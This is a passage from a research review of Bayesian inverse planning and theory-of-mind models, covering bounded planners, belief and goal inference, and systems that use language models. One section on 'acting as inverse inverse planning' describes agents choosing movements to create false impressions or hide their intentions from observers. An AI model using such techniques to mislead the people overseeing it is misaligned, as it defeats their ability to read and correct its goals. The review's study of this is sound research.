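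The results on human data were closer. In chess, the researchers assumed that every player wants to win and modelled a player's thinking as a tree search with an unknown number of steps. For players grouped by rating, the model predicted 44.17 per cent of moves, against 43.77 per cent for an earlier method that varied how much the search explored. In a game where one player describes a colour and another tries to pick it out, the budget model and a softmax model were within a percentage point of each other, and which did better depended on how the researchers grouped the games.

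The inferred budgets were more informative than these small gains. In chess, the inferred number of search steps rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. The model did not assume that stronger players or longer games involve more thought, so this pattern supports interpreting the budget as a measure of planning.

### Goals that nobody has listed

All of these observers choose from a short list of goals. In real life the list can be very long, and SIPS would need particles for every goal on it. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) removed the short list from Block Words. The agent might be spelling any English word of three to eight letters, and the available blocks allowed between 145 and 807 words.

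Their observer guesses goals from what the agent has built so far. If the agent has stacked "ink", a simple statistical model of spelling may suggest "pink". At each step, the algorithm:

1. proposes N new words that would complete part of what is on the table
2. simulates how an agent would have acted from the start if it had wanted each word
3. weights each new word by the probability of the word and the observed actions, divided by the probability of proposing that word
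4. reweights the older guesses by the latest action and resamples down to N.

The division in the third step corrects for some words coming to mind more easily than others. The simulation then removes plausible guesses that don't explain the agent's behaviour. If the agent puts "t" on top of "p", for example, the simulation removes "pink" as a completion of "ink", because someone who wanted "pink" would not have covered the "p".

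One hundred people played the game, with 50 seeing each of 16 scenarios, and typed in as many guesses as they liked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how far the models' guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions and 0 means no words in common:

| Method | Overlap with people's guesses |
|---|---|
| Word completion alone | 0.30–0.32 |
| Exact inference over every possible word | 0.31 |
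| Completion followed by inverse planning | 0.33–0.36 |
| One half of the participants against the other | 0.44 |

The combined method matched people's judgements most closely when it used only two particles. It also reproduced some of their errors, such as keeping an early guess after a misleading start. The differences are small, and the researchers had fitted the settings to the same judgements. The clearest evidence for planning comes from scenarios like the one with "pink", where both people and the combined method were considerably more accurate than word completion alone.

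The agent in this model also differs from the 2020 one. It searches up to a fixed budget to estimate the cost of reaching the goal after each action, then picks an action by softmax on those estimates. The observer can therefore compute each action's probability directly, instead of relying on a particle to match the exact path. A larger budget brought the model closer to people's judgements, while a more sophisticated search strategy made the fit slightly worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may not imagine another person's search in detail when there are many possible goals. This counts against treating SIPS's success in the maze as evidence that observers simulate each step of someone's search.

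### Limited planning since 2024

Later models have often kept the simpler agent. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) applies a softmax to the estimated costs of plans that start from the state the agent believes it is in. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) extends SIPS to infer goals, rewards, costs and beliefs together.

Other work has widened the set of hypotheses. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) represents hypotheses about a demonstrator's intention as Python programs, which can express subgoals, the order of steps and constraints on where objects go. It allows for limits in how the demonstrator plans both the steps and the movements that carry them out. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers what a driver tends to overlook. It reliably recovered the biases of simulated drivers in real traffic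 scenes, but assumed that the observer already knew the reward.

An observer can learn about an agent's planning only in situations where planning affects behaviour. In an empty room, an agent walks straight to the gem whatever its planning budget. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, using simulated agents that paid to uncover rewards in a branching tree and looked one, two or three steps ahead. In a tree two levels deep, all three kinds behaved alike, and the observer identified the right one a third of the time, no better than chance. In trees five or six levels deep, the observer identified it about 70 per cent of the time after five runs.

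How far people look ahead also changes from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used neural networks to infer a reward together with a planning depth that depends on the situation. They used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway:

| Method | Actions predicted, crossing | Actions predicted, overtaking |
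|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited planning | 55% | 63% |
| One fixed depth | 61% | 65% |
| Depth that varies with the situation | 65% | 72% |
| Copying behaviour without inferring a reward | 69% | 79% |

Modelling people as planning to a limited depth improved predictions of their behaviour, and letting the depth vary improved them further, though simply copying behaviour still predicted best. The rewards inferred on the two tasks changed much less. Those inferred with unlimited planning and those inferred with variable-depth planning had correlations of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, not far below the correlations between repeated runs of the same method.

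## Inferring beliefs and using speech as evidence, 2017–2025

The agents in the maze games could see every wall, key and gem, so a detour usually meant that the agent had planned short-sightedly. People also take detours because they don't know what is round the corner. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied what observers conclude from such detours.

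In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. He can see a Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. That truck was not on campus, so an observer who considered only the trucks he could reach would not have named it as his goal.

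### Two unknowns and one action

As with Sally and the vending machine, the observer's program can sample the student's belief as well as his goal. In a smaller version of the problem, a Mexican truck and a Lebanese truck are parked behind separate buildings, one on the left and one on the right. The student thinks he knows which truck is where, but he may be wrong.

```
Infer({ model() {
  var want = uniformDraw(['mexican', 'lebanese']);
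  var mexicanSide = uniformDraw(['left', 'right']);
  observe(chooseDirection(want, mexicanSide), 'left');
  return { want: want, mexicanSide: mexicanSide };
}});
```

Here `mexicanSide` is where the student thinks the Mexican truck is, and `chooseDirection` is a softmax choice based on that belief. Suppose heading for the truck he wants is worth 2 more to him than heading for the other. With α = 1, he has a 0.88 probability of going to the side where he thinks the truck he wants is. He goes left, finds the Lebanese truck there and turns back.

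| He wants | He thinks the Mexican truck is | Probability of going left | Posterior after he goes left | Posterior after he turns back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | on the left | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Mexican | on the right | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Lebanese | on the left | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Lebanese | on the right | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

His first move leaves two equally probable explanations, as Sally's five presses of button b did. It also links his taste and his belief, so evidence about one is now evidence about the other. When he turns back, he has seen where the trucks are, so this second move depends only on his taste. It raises the probability that he wants Mexican food from 0.5 to 0.88 and, through the link, the probability that he had expected the Mexican truck on the left to 0.79.

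Baker and colleagues' full model repeats this calculation at every step of the walk. The student is a softmax agent in a POMDP who notices everything in his line of sight and incurs a small penalty for each step. The model includes no separate desire for information. The student looks behind the building because the chance of finding a better lunch there outweighs the penalty for walking.

### Comparison with simpler accounts

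In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 short animations of such walks and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally thought was in the far spot. In the second, 176 people saw paths through a building with three food carts and had to work out where each cart was. They knew which carts the walker preferred and that the walker's two favourites might be closed.

For example, a walker sees the north cart, leaves it, looks at the west cart and returns to the north one. The north cart must be his second choice, since he left it to look for something better and then settled for it. The west cart must be his favourite, because otherwise he would have gone on to look in the east, and it must be closed, because otherwise he would have stayed there. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, which matched the model's inference.

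Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. The first assumes the walker already knows where everything is, and the second assumes walking takes no effort. The third leaves out mental states and predicts people's ratings from how far he moves towards each place, using weights fitted to those ratings. The table gives cross-validated correlations with people's average judgements.

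| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Positions of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement cues did almost as well as the full model on beliefs, so the belief results are weak evidence that people reason about plans. The cues did much worse on desires and on the carts, even though the researchers had fitted 48 weights for the cart task alone. The 0.91 for desires rests on few distinct cases, because the 73 animations fall into seven basic types, and within a type the model's predictions had almost no relation to people's desire ratings. The cart experiment is the most convincing of the three tests, because participants had to infer facts about the world from what the walker must have seen.

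### An utterance as one more observation

If the student in the smaller example says "I'm getting tacos" as he sets off to the left, the observer adds a line to the program:

```
  observe(chooseWords(want), "I'm getting tacos");
```

Suppose he would say this with probability 0.2 if he wanted Mexican food and 0.01 if he wanted Lebanese. Given his move and his remark, the probability that he wants Mexican food is 0.95. The probability that he thinks the Mexican truck is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.84, although he said nothing about where the truck was.

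The difficulty is in writing `chooseWords`, which has to give a probability to any sentence a person might say. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, used a language model for this. They added a robot to the maze game with doors, keys and gems. The robot helps a human player to reach one of four gems, and an outside observer has to infer which one. For each goal, the program computes a plan for the whole team and then treats the player's instruction as follows:

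1. It follows the plan without noise and lists the robot's important actions, such as unlocking a door or handing over a key.
2. If there are any, it assumes that the player gives an instruction with probability 0.95.
3. It gives GPT-3 the list, along with seven examples of actions paired with instructions, and reads off the probability of the player's exact words.

The posterior is then

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) · P(words | plan) · ∏ P(action | state, plan)

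GPT-3 supplies only the middle term and does not guess the goal; the planner does the rest. In one maze, the player says "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" This makes the yellow and blue gems the likely goals before anyone has moved, because the player can reach the green gem without help and the red gem is closer to a red door. Later movements provide the evidence to choose between the yellow and blue gems.

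Ying and colleagues treat the player and the robot as a single agent with one plan. This avoids modelling what each thinks the other thinks, but they admit that it leaves the player no reason to speak, since the robot is assumed to know the plan already.

They showed 20 such episodes to 120 people, half of whom also saw the instructions. The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.96 with instructions and 0.93 without. A version that ignored the instructions still correlated at 0.87 with the judgments of people who had seen them, so actions account for much of the agreement. Instructions mattered most at the start, when they raised the average probability people gave the true goal from 0.23 to 0.51. By the end, the two groups were almost equal, at 0.94 and 0.92.

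### Choosing how to help

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) makes the robot the observer. Its method, Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Plan Search (CLIPS), assumes that a person mentions only a few of the actions in the plan. The program therefore sums the probability of the person's words over every short list of actions that could have led to them. If someone asks for one red key but needs two to reach the only gem that fits, the robot fetches both.

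The team plan gives a probability to the robot's actions as well as the person's. If the robot conditioned on its own actions, it might conclude from having stood still so far that the person wanted something that required no help. CLIPS therefore calls `observe` only on what the person does and says. An observer outside the team can properly condition on the robot's actions too.

To choose an action, the robot calculates the expected cost of each one:

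expected cost of a = Σ_g P(g | evidence) · (cost of reaching g after a)

The robot takes the action with the lowest expected number of steps across the possible goals, which is not always the best action for the most probable goal. In one problem, a person asks the robot to unlock one of two red doors, only one of which leads to both the blue and the green gem. Suppose unlocking that door puts either gem 8 steps away, while unlocking the other puts the blue gem 5 steps away and the green one 20. If the probability that the person wants the blue gem is 0.7, the expected distances are 8 and 9.5 steps, so the robot unlocks the first door. It would unlock the other only if that probability were above 0.8.

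Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and on 25 household tasks, such as laying a table, in the VirtualHome simulator. The baselines used only instructions, used only actions, or carried out the instruction literally without considering the person's goal. The researchers also tested GPT-4V, a 2023 model that accepts images, on the maze problems. The table shows the average probability each method assigned to the true goal, the share of the best helping actions it chose, and the length of the resulting plan relative to CLIPS.

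| Method | True goal, maze | Best help chosen, maze | Plan length, maze | True goal, household | Plan length, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 83% | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 40% | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal instruction | – | 54% | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 37% | – | – | – |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 85% | – | – | – |

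The gap between CLIPS and the baselines is partly due to the choice of problems, many of which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built around ambiguous or incomplete instructions. The plan lengths come from a simulated person who follows the kind of team plan that CLIPS assumes, so they don't measure how much time a real person would save. GPT-4V did little better than guessing at random among four gems. It saw only the last frame of each animation and had no worked examples, and its result is little evidence of how the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

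CLIPS never asks questions. Its cost formula assumes the robot will know the person's goal from the next step onwards, so it assigns no value to finding out the goal. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a kitchen robot that asks a question only when it expects the answer to be informative enough to justify the interruption. For example, someone says they want a quick Italian dinner and puts pasta in the pot. Several dishes are still possible, so the robot asks whether they want red or white sauce. The method also doesn't use a fixed list of goals.

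### Statements about what someone believes

People also talk about each other's beliefs, and an observer's posterior can be used to judge whether such talk is plausible. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, hid the keys in boxes and asked people to rate statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." In their model, a language model first translates the sentence into epistemic logic, a formal language for what agents know and believe:

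```
(believes player
  (exists (?k - key)
    (and (iscolor ?k red) (inside ?k box1))))
```

The program then infers the player's goal and beliefs from the player's movements, and adds up the posterior probability of every hypothesis in which the formula is true. In one maze, the player picks up a red key, which makes sense only if the player wants one particular gem, and that gem also requires a blue key. When the player walks past box 1, the program infers that the player probably doesn't believe there is a blue key inside.

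One hundred people each rated statements in nine of 18 such scenarios. The ratings correlated at 0.86 with the model's posterior, and at 0.92 with a different quantity:

P(actions | statement) / (P(actions | statement) + P(actions | its negation))

This score measures only the evidence for a statement and ignores its initial probability. Suppose a key is equally likely to be in any of three boxes. Before the player moves, the statement "the key is in box 1 or box 2" has a probability of 2/3 but an evidence score of 0.5. People's ratings were closer to the evidence score, so people seem reluctant to attribute a belief to someone who has done nothing to show it.

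The player in this model always knows where the keys are, which rules out false beliefs and doubts. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) removed that assumption in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Their player assigns a probability to each possible arrangement of the keys, and each word about belief requires a minimum probability: 0.20 for "might", 0.70 for "likely", 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "must". A player who gives a 40 per cent chance to a key being in box 3 therefore believes that it might be there, but not that it is. "Knows" requires the player to believe something that is true.

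In one scenario, the player first walks away from box 3, and both people and the model find it fairly plausible that the player believes the box is empty. The player then finds box 2 empty and heads back towards box 3. Ratings of the statement that the player currently believes box 3 is empty fall, but ratings of "The player initially believed that box 3 was empty" fall less. The player may at first have been sure that box 3 was empty, or may only have thought box 2 was the better choice.

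Participants wrote the sentences, and about 200 others rated a selection of them in 20 scenarios. The table gives the correlation with the average ratings.

| Model | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Player heads straight for the gem and ignores keys | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Player's beliefs are always true | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, with images, descriptions and examples | 0.59 | 0.41 |

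Ying and colleagues chose the thresholds to fit these same ratings, which favours the full model, but they report that it stayed ahead even with deliberately bad settings. They also ran a test that did not depend on the ratings, using all 469 sentences that participants had written. About 70 per cent of the time, the model scored a sentence higher in the scenario the sentence described than in others on the same map. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did so 59 per cent of the time for current beliefs and 38 per cent for initial ones.

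The program checks every combination of goal, belief and key arrangement (up to 5,940), and the largest cases take about 20 seconds per action.

### Deciding whether to watch

The people in the cart experiment learned about a building by watching someone who could see more of it. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) examines when watching someone else is worth the time. Players in a treasure hunt need an amulet that one of several wizards holds. Another character knows which wizard has it but may be looking for a different treasure. At each step, the player can either watch that character move, for a small penalty, or make their own move, for a larger one.

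The model simulates where the other character might go for each of its possible goals, and calculates how much watching it would shorten the player's own route. It watches only if the expected saving exceeds the penalty for watching. Over 54 versions of the game, the number of steps the model spent watching correlated at 0.83 with the average for about 200 people. On one map, people watched for 2.9 steps on average, roughly until the character turned towards a particular wizard. When the map had two more wizards, so that the same path took longer to become informative, they watched for 7. Most people did not watch at all if they were close to the wizards and the character was far from them.

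A model that watched whenever it expected to learn something, regardless of the alternative, finished with an average cost of 78.9, compared with 76.7 for the full model and 77.4 for people. Weighing the alternative therefore reduced the average cost only slightly on these maps. The character always knew where the amulet was, so the experiment doesn't show how people decide whether to watch someone who may be mistaken.

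### Acting for an observer

Someone who knows that others are watching can choose movements to influence what they infer. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to make animations. In its example, a baby can crawl towards some candy or a cupcake. Suppose a baby who wants the cupcake would go south with probability 0.6 and west with probability 0.3, while one who wants the candy would go south with probability 0.8 and west with probability 0.05. South is the better move for reaching the cupcake, but an observer who sees the baby go south gives the cupcake a probability of only 0.43. An observer who sees it go west gives the cupcake 0.86, so an actor playing a baby who wants the cupcake should go west.

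Their program searches for a sequence of movements that keeps the observer's posterior for a chosen goal as high as possible throughout. In one set of animations, a robot is supposed to be helping a weaker character across a kitchen. When the robot did what was best for its goal, it often had nothing to do, and only 6 per cent of viewers thought it was helping. That rose to 73 per cent when the program chose the robot's movements to make its goal clear to viewers.

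The method can also produce false impressions. Chandra and colleagues made a character strain as it pulled a light box up a hill. In 69 per cent of comparisons, viewers judged this box heavier than one that weighed five times as much. Roboticists have used similar calculations to make a robot's intentions easier to read, and others have used them to hide an agent's intentions from an adversary. An observer who assumes that an agent hiding its intentions is only pursuing its goal will draw the wrong conclusion, because the agent chose its movements with that assumption in mind.

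## Language models that write or replace the agent program, 2023–2026

An observer's program needs the rules of the agent's world, a map, a list of the goals and beliefs the agent might have, and a planner. Researchers wrote all of this by hand for the maze games, and most of it would be useless in a kitchen or an office. Since 2023, they have used language models to reduce this work in three ways. A language model can translate a description of a scene into formal code for a hand-written agent program. It can also write the environment program and parts of the agent program, or it can supply the hypotheses and the probabilities of actions itself, so no planner has to run.

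### From a description to a posterior

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, replaced the pictures of the maze game with short texts about a game show. A contestant, Alice, wants a gold, silver or bronze trophy. Each text describes where the trophies are, which keys open which doors, and what Alice has done so far. NIPE gets from the text to a posterior as follows:

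1. GPT-3.5 translates each sentence into code. A sentence that places the bronze trophy behind a red door becomes a condition on a program that generates maps. A rule about keys becomes an action in PDDL, and a report of Alice's behaviour becomes a list of moves or a subgoal, such as holding two keys.
2. NIPE discards translations that fail its checks for valid, working code, and draws a map that meets the conditions.
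3. For each trophy, A* search computes how much it would cost Alice to get there after each possible move. A softmax turns these costs into probabilities.
4. NIPE multiplies the probabilities of Alice's actual moves by a prior that favours nearby trophies, P(goal) ∝ 1/cost, and normalises the result.

In one text, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of Alice, the silver one 3 steps south and the bronze one 5 steps south. Alice walks 4 steps south. Suppose α = 1, each step costs 1, and Alice can stop once she reaches the trophy she wants. If she wants a trophy straight ahead, she takes each step towards it with probability 0.71. If she wanted the silver trophy, she would walk past it with probability 0.09.

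| Trophy | Prior | After three steps south | After four steps south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, 2 steps east | 0.48 | 0.001 | less than 0.001 |
| Silver, 3 steps south | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Bronze, 5 steps south | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.83 |

NIPE and the human participants both strongly favoured bronze. When Ying and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly, both favoured silver, perhaps because it was closer to where Alice started.

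Forty-six people rated the trophies in 18 such texts. Their average ratings correlated at 0.93 with NIPE's posterior, 0.66 with GPT-4's direct answers and 0.10 with GPT-3.5's. The direct answers matched people's ratings least well when the text stated an unusual rule, that a key opens only doors of a different colour. On those texts, GPT-4's correlation was close to zero and GPT-3.5's was negative. GPT-3.5 also did the translation for NIPE, so it could evidently write down rules that it could not reason with.

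Ying and colleagues excluded six participants who disagreed with the majority on most texts, which makes the average ratings easier to match. The translation prompts also contained worked examples from the same game. The models that answered directly saw only the text, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of a formal description from that of Bayesian inference.

### Programs for the environment and the agent

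*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (LIRAS) uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to read the instructions given to human participants and write a complete PDDL description of the environment. The model then specifies the settings of an agent model: the possible goals, beliefs, rewards and action costs, and what the agent can see. It also identifies what is in each square of each picture. An extension of Sequential Inverse Plan Search computes the posterior.

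In every LIRAS program, the agent keeps its beliefs consistent with what it sees and chooses actions by softmax, so the language model does not invent a way of planning. Its prompt, which is the same for every task, contains a tutorial and one toy example.

The tasks included the food-truck walks of Baker and colleagues, an astronaut crossing different terrains to collect packages, and the maze game under several rules about keys. In the ablation, Gemini received the program it had written and answered the question itself, without running inference. The table gives correlations with people's average judgements.

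| Judgement | LIRAS | Same program, no inference | Gemini 2.0 Flash directly | OpenAI o3 directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut, value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut, cost of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Maze, one key per door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
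| Maze, two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Maze, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Maze, keys of another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Maze with an assistant | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.81 |

The formal description helped Gemini 2.0 Flash in some of the mazes but hardly at all with the trucks and the astronaut. Most of the improvement came from running the inference. o3, a reasoning model from 2025, performed much closer to LIRAS. It scored slightly higher than LIRAS on three of the nine judgements, although the confidence intervals overlap. In most of the mazes, both systems agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half.

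o3 had more trouble when a change in the rules changed the meaning of a move. In one maze, an agent passes up the nearest blue keys and heads for one further away. If each key works only once, this suggests gem B, because an agent that wanted any of the others would have taken a closer key. If keys are reusable, the distant key also opens the way to gem A. People and LIRAS then rated A and B about equally, while the models that answered directly still chose B.

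On food-truck judgements from the same study, LIRAS's automated approach matched Baker and colleagues' hand-written model on beliefs but fell short of the hand-written model's 0.91 on desires. LIRAS also needs a grid, an explicit list of actions, and rules that a person would take for granted, such as the rule that nobody can walk through buildings.

### Behaviour as code

Other researchers have dropped goals from the agent program. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, point out that a driver who sees someone step onto a crossing can predict what happens next without knowing where the person is going. Their method, ROTE, asks a language model for many short Python programs that could have produced the observed actions. For an agent that goes up whenever it can and otherwise down, one of them might be:

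```
def act(observation):
    if observation.is_free('up'):
        return 'up'
    return 'down'
```

Each program predicts a single action at each step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With six actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction contributes 0.9 to the likelihood and a wrong one 0.02. One wrong prediction therefore makes a program's likelihood 45 times lower than that of a program that gets every step right, though a strong enough prior, which favours short programs, can offset this. ROTE predicts the next action by averaging the predictions of the best programs, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

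Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world with coloured blocks, on ten scripted agents and on ten people who acted out the same scripts. ROTE predicted actions more accurately than a neural network trained to copy behaviour, language models that predicted the next action directly, and AutoToM (described below). It also beat all three in a household simulator where the agents were language models. All the language models were small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters.

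Averaged across tasks, ROTE predicted people's next actions about as accurately as 25 human judges. It did better than the judges on repetitive patterns, but much worse on a clockwise patrol and on moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE took longer to predict a single step than the behaviour-copying network or direct prompting. Over many steps, its running time grew far more slowly than theirs because it could rerun its programs without calling the language model.

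Jha and colleagues compared two ways of computing ROTE's posterior. They found that replacing improbable programs with new ones helped early in a trajectory when the initial set of programs was small, but helped less when the set was larger. They did not test ROTE without Bayesian weighting.

ROTE can predict that someone will carry toys to the chairs without explaining why. If the chairs disappeared, a program that contained only the routine would not indicate where the person would want the toys instead. *GRACE* (2025) keeps the reward and writes it as code. A language model repeatedly revises Python reward functions using expert demonstrations, producing a reward that people can read and check.

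*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses program synthesis to model mistakes on grid puzzles. A language model edits a correct solution program until the program produces the wrong answer that a person or machine gave. The researchers run every edited program and accept it if its output matches that answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in grids of ten or more cells. A match shows that the program can produce the mistake, but not that the person followed the same rule, because different edits may lead to the same wrong answer.

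### Likelihoods from a language model

A language model can also estimate how likely an action would be for someone with a given goal. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) described a walk between three restaurants to GPT-4o, which wrote 20 hypotheses about the walker's tastes. At every step, they made a separate request for each hypothesis, asking how likely the possible moves would be if it were true. They then applied Bayes' rule using ordinary arithmetic.

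In one walk, the walker leaves the Chinese restaurant, goes far enough to see that the Japanese one is closed, and comes back. The method assigned a 48 per cent probability to the hypothesis that he liked Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o assigned that hypothesis 12 per cent when it did all the steps in a single response and 1 per cent when it answered directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open but the walker still turned back, the method assigned the hypothesis 0.3 per cent.

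In a second experiment, Gelpí and colleagues isolated the arithmetic, using ten walks, seven language models and a fixed set of hypotheses. They compared each result with that of an exact Bayesian observer. When the posterior was calculated arithmetically from likelihoods, the correlation was statistically significant for all seven models and reached 0.94 for GPT-4o. When the language model combined the same kind of likelihoods itself, the correlation was significant only for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. When the models answered directly, the correlation was not significant for any of them.

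The exact calculation therefore mattered most for the weaker models. GPT-4o did about equally well with or without it, so its improvement came from considering each hypothesis separately. The experiment had no human participants, so it measures agreement with a formal model of the walker, and any agreement with people is inferred from earlier studies.

Gelpí and colleagues also tested their method on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about a person looking for objects in an apartment. On 300 questions about the person's goal, the method with GPT-4 was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 34.0 per cent for GPT-4 alone and 74.0 per cent for people. Accuracy on goal questions rose from 2.7 to 80.4 per cent when the person had just learned something new, but only from 42.7 to 46.6 per cent when the person had a false belief.

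### Choosing the variables automatically

In the restaurant experiments, the researchers had already chosen the relevant variables, tastes and beliefs about opening hours. *Who Knows What* (2026) points out that BIP-ALM and LIMP, earlier systems for answering questions about households, also assume that goals and beliefs concern the locations of objects. In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose the variables as well.

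AutoToM starts with a small model of the latest time step. The language model proposes a few values for each hidden variable and estimates each conditional probability, such as the probability of an action given a belief and a goal. AutoToM combines these into a posterior for the question and scores the model by

score = −(entropy of the posterior) − (cost per variable) × (number of hidden variables)

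The entropy is high when the answer is uncertain. If the score is too low, AutoToM adds another variable, such as the agent's goal, or brings in an earlier time step.

In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them without her knowledge. She starts to arrange them in a bouquet, and AutoToM has to infer whether she believes they are fresh. Its first model includes what she observed and believed but not what she did, and gives each answer a probability of 0.50. The entropy is 0.693 and the cost is 0.04, so the score is −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. AutoToM then adds her action and goal to the model, which makes her use of the roses evidence about her belief.

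With GPT-4o as its language model, AutoToM averaged 80.9 per cent on five sets of questions, against 63.4 per cent for GPT-4o alone. When the researchers specified the variables, it scored 82.7 per cent, so choosing them automatically reduced accuracy only slightly. The ablations removed parts of the search for a model but kept the Bayesian calculation. Using only the last time step lowered accuracy considerably. Using every time step took more computation and also lowered accuracy, because irrelevant events influenced the result.

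The comparison with GPT-4o on its own is therefore the only evidence here about explicit inference. AutoToM's gain varied by task: it raised accuracy from 82.4 to 86.9 per cent on BigToM, which consists of short stories like Kavya's, and from 44.0 to 75.5 per cent on the long household scenes of MMToM-QA.

### Training a small model to correct a large one

A language model's estimate of an action's probability may reflect how people write about kitchens more than how a particular agent searches one. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, corrected the estimates of a large model with a small one that they had trained on 1,000 simulated episodes in apartments. The corrected probability is

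P(a) ∝ P_large(a) × P_small, trained(a) / P_small, untrained(a)

where every term also depends on the state, the goal and the belief. Suppose the large model gives opening the cabinet a probability of 0.4 and leaving the room 0.6. If training raised the small model's probability for the cabinet from 0.5 to 0.8, the corrected probability for the cabinet is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.24), or about 0.73.

The large model was Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the small one was the 8-billion-parameter version. A Bayesian planner added up the log-likelihoods for each pair of goal and belief. Given both video and text, it answered 81.3 per cent of the 600 MMToM-QA questions correctly, compared with 76.7 per cent for the best earlier method and 93.0 per cent for people.

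| Source of the action probabilities | Accuracy in the Bayesian planner |
|---|---|
| 8B model, untrained | 65.2% |
| 8B model, trained on simulated episodes | 75.7% |
| 405B model, untrained | 69.4% |
| 405B model, corrected by the 8B model | 81.3% |

A model 50 times as large added about 4 percentage points, while the correction added about 12, so better likelihoods made a large difference even though the inference procedure stayed the same. The training episodes came from the same simulator as the test questions, but accuracy stayed near 80 per cent when the researchers moved the scenes to settings such as a medieval castle or a spaceship.

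With text alone, the planner scored 77.8 per cent, compared with 61.5 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 55.6 for o3-mini. Those models were not trained on the simulator, so the gap combines the effects of training and Bayesian inference.

### Language models that answer directly in 2026

Newer comparisons do not always favour explicit inference. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) compared several methods using the same model, Qwen3-32B. On questions with a single belief, AutoToM answered 90.6 per cent correctly about beliefs and 74.6 per cent about actions. Qwen3-32B by itself scored 94.7 and 76.7, and SimToM, which prompts the model to take the character's perspective first, scored 98.0 and 95.0. This fits AutoToM's own results, where explicit inference added least on short stories. If a model can already answer a simple question, splitting the question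 into many estimated probabilities creates more chances for error.

More reasoning does not reliably help either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, generally do no better on questions about mental states than comparable models without that training. Wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning, and limiting its length improved accuracy. On one benchmark, removing the multiple-choice options greatly improved R1's performance, so the question format may explain some of the low scores models get when they answer directly.

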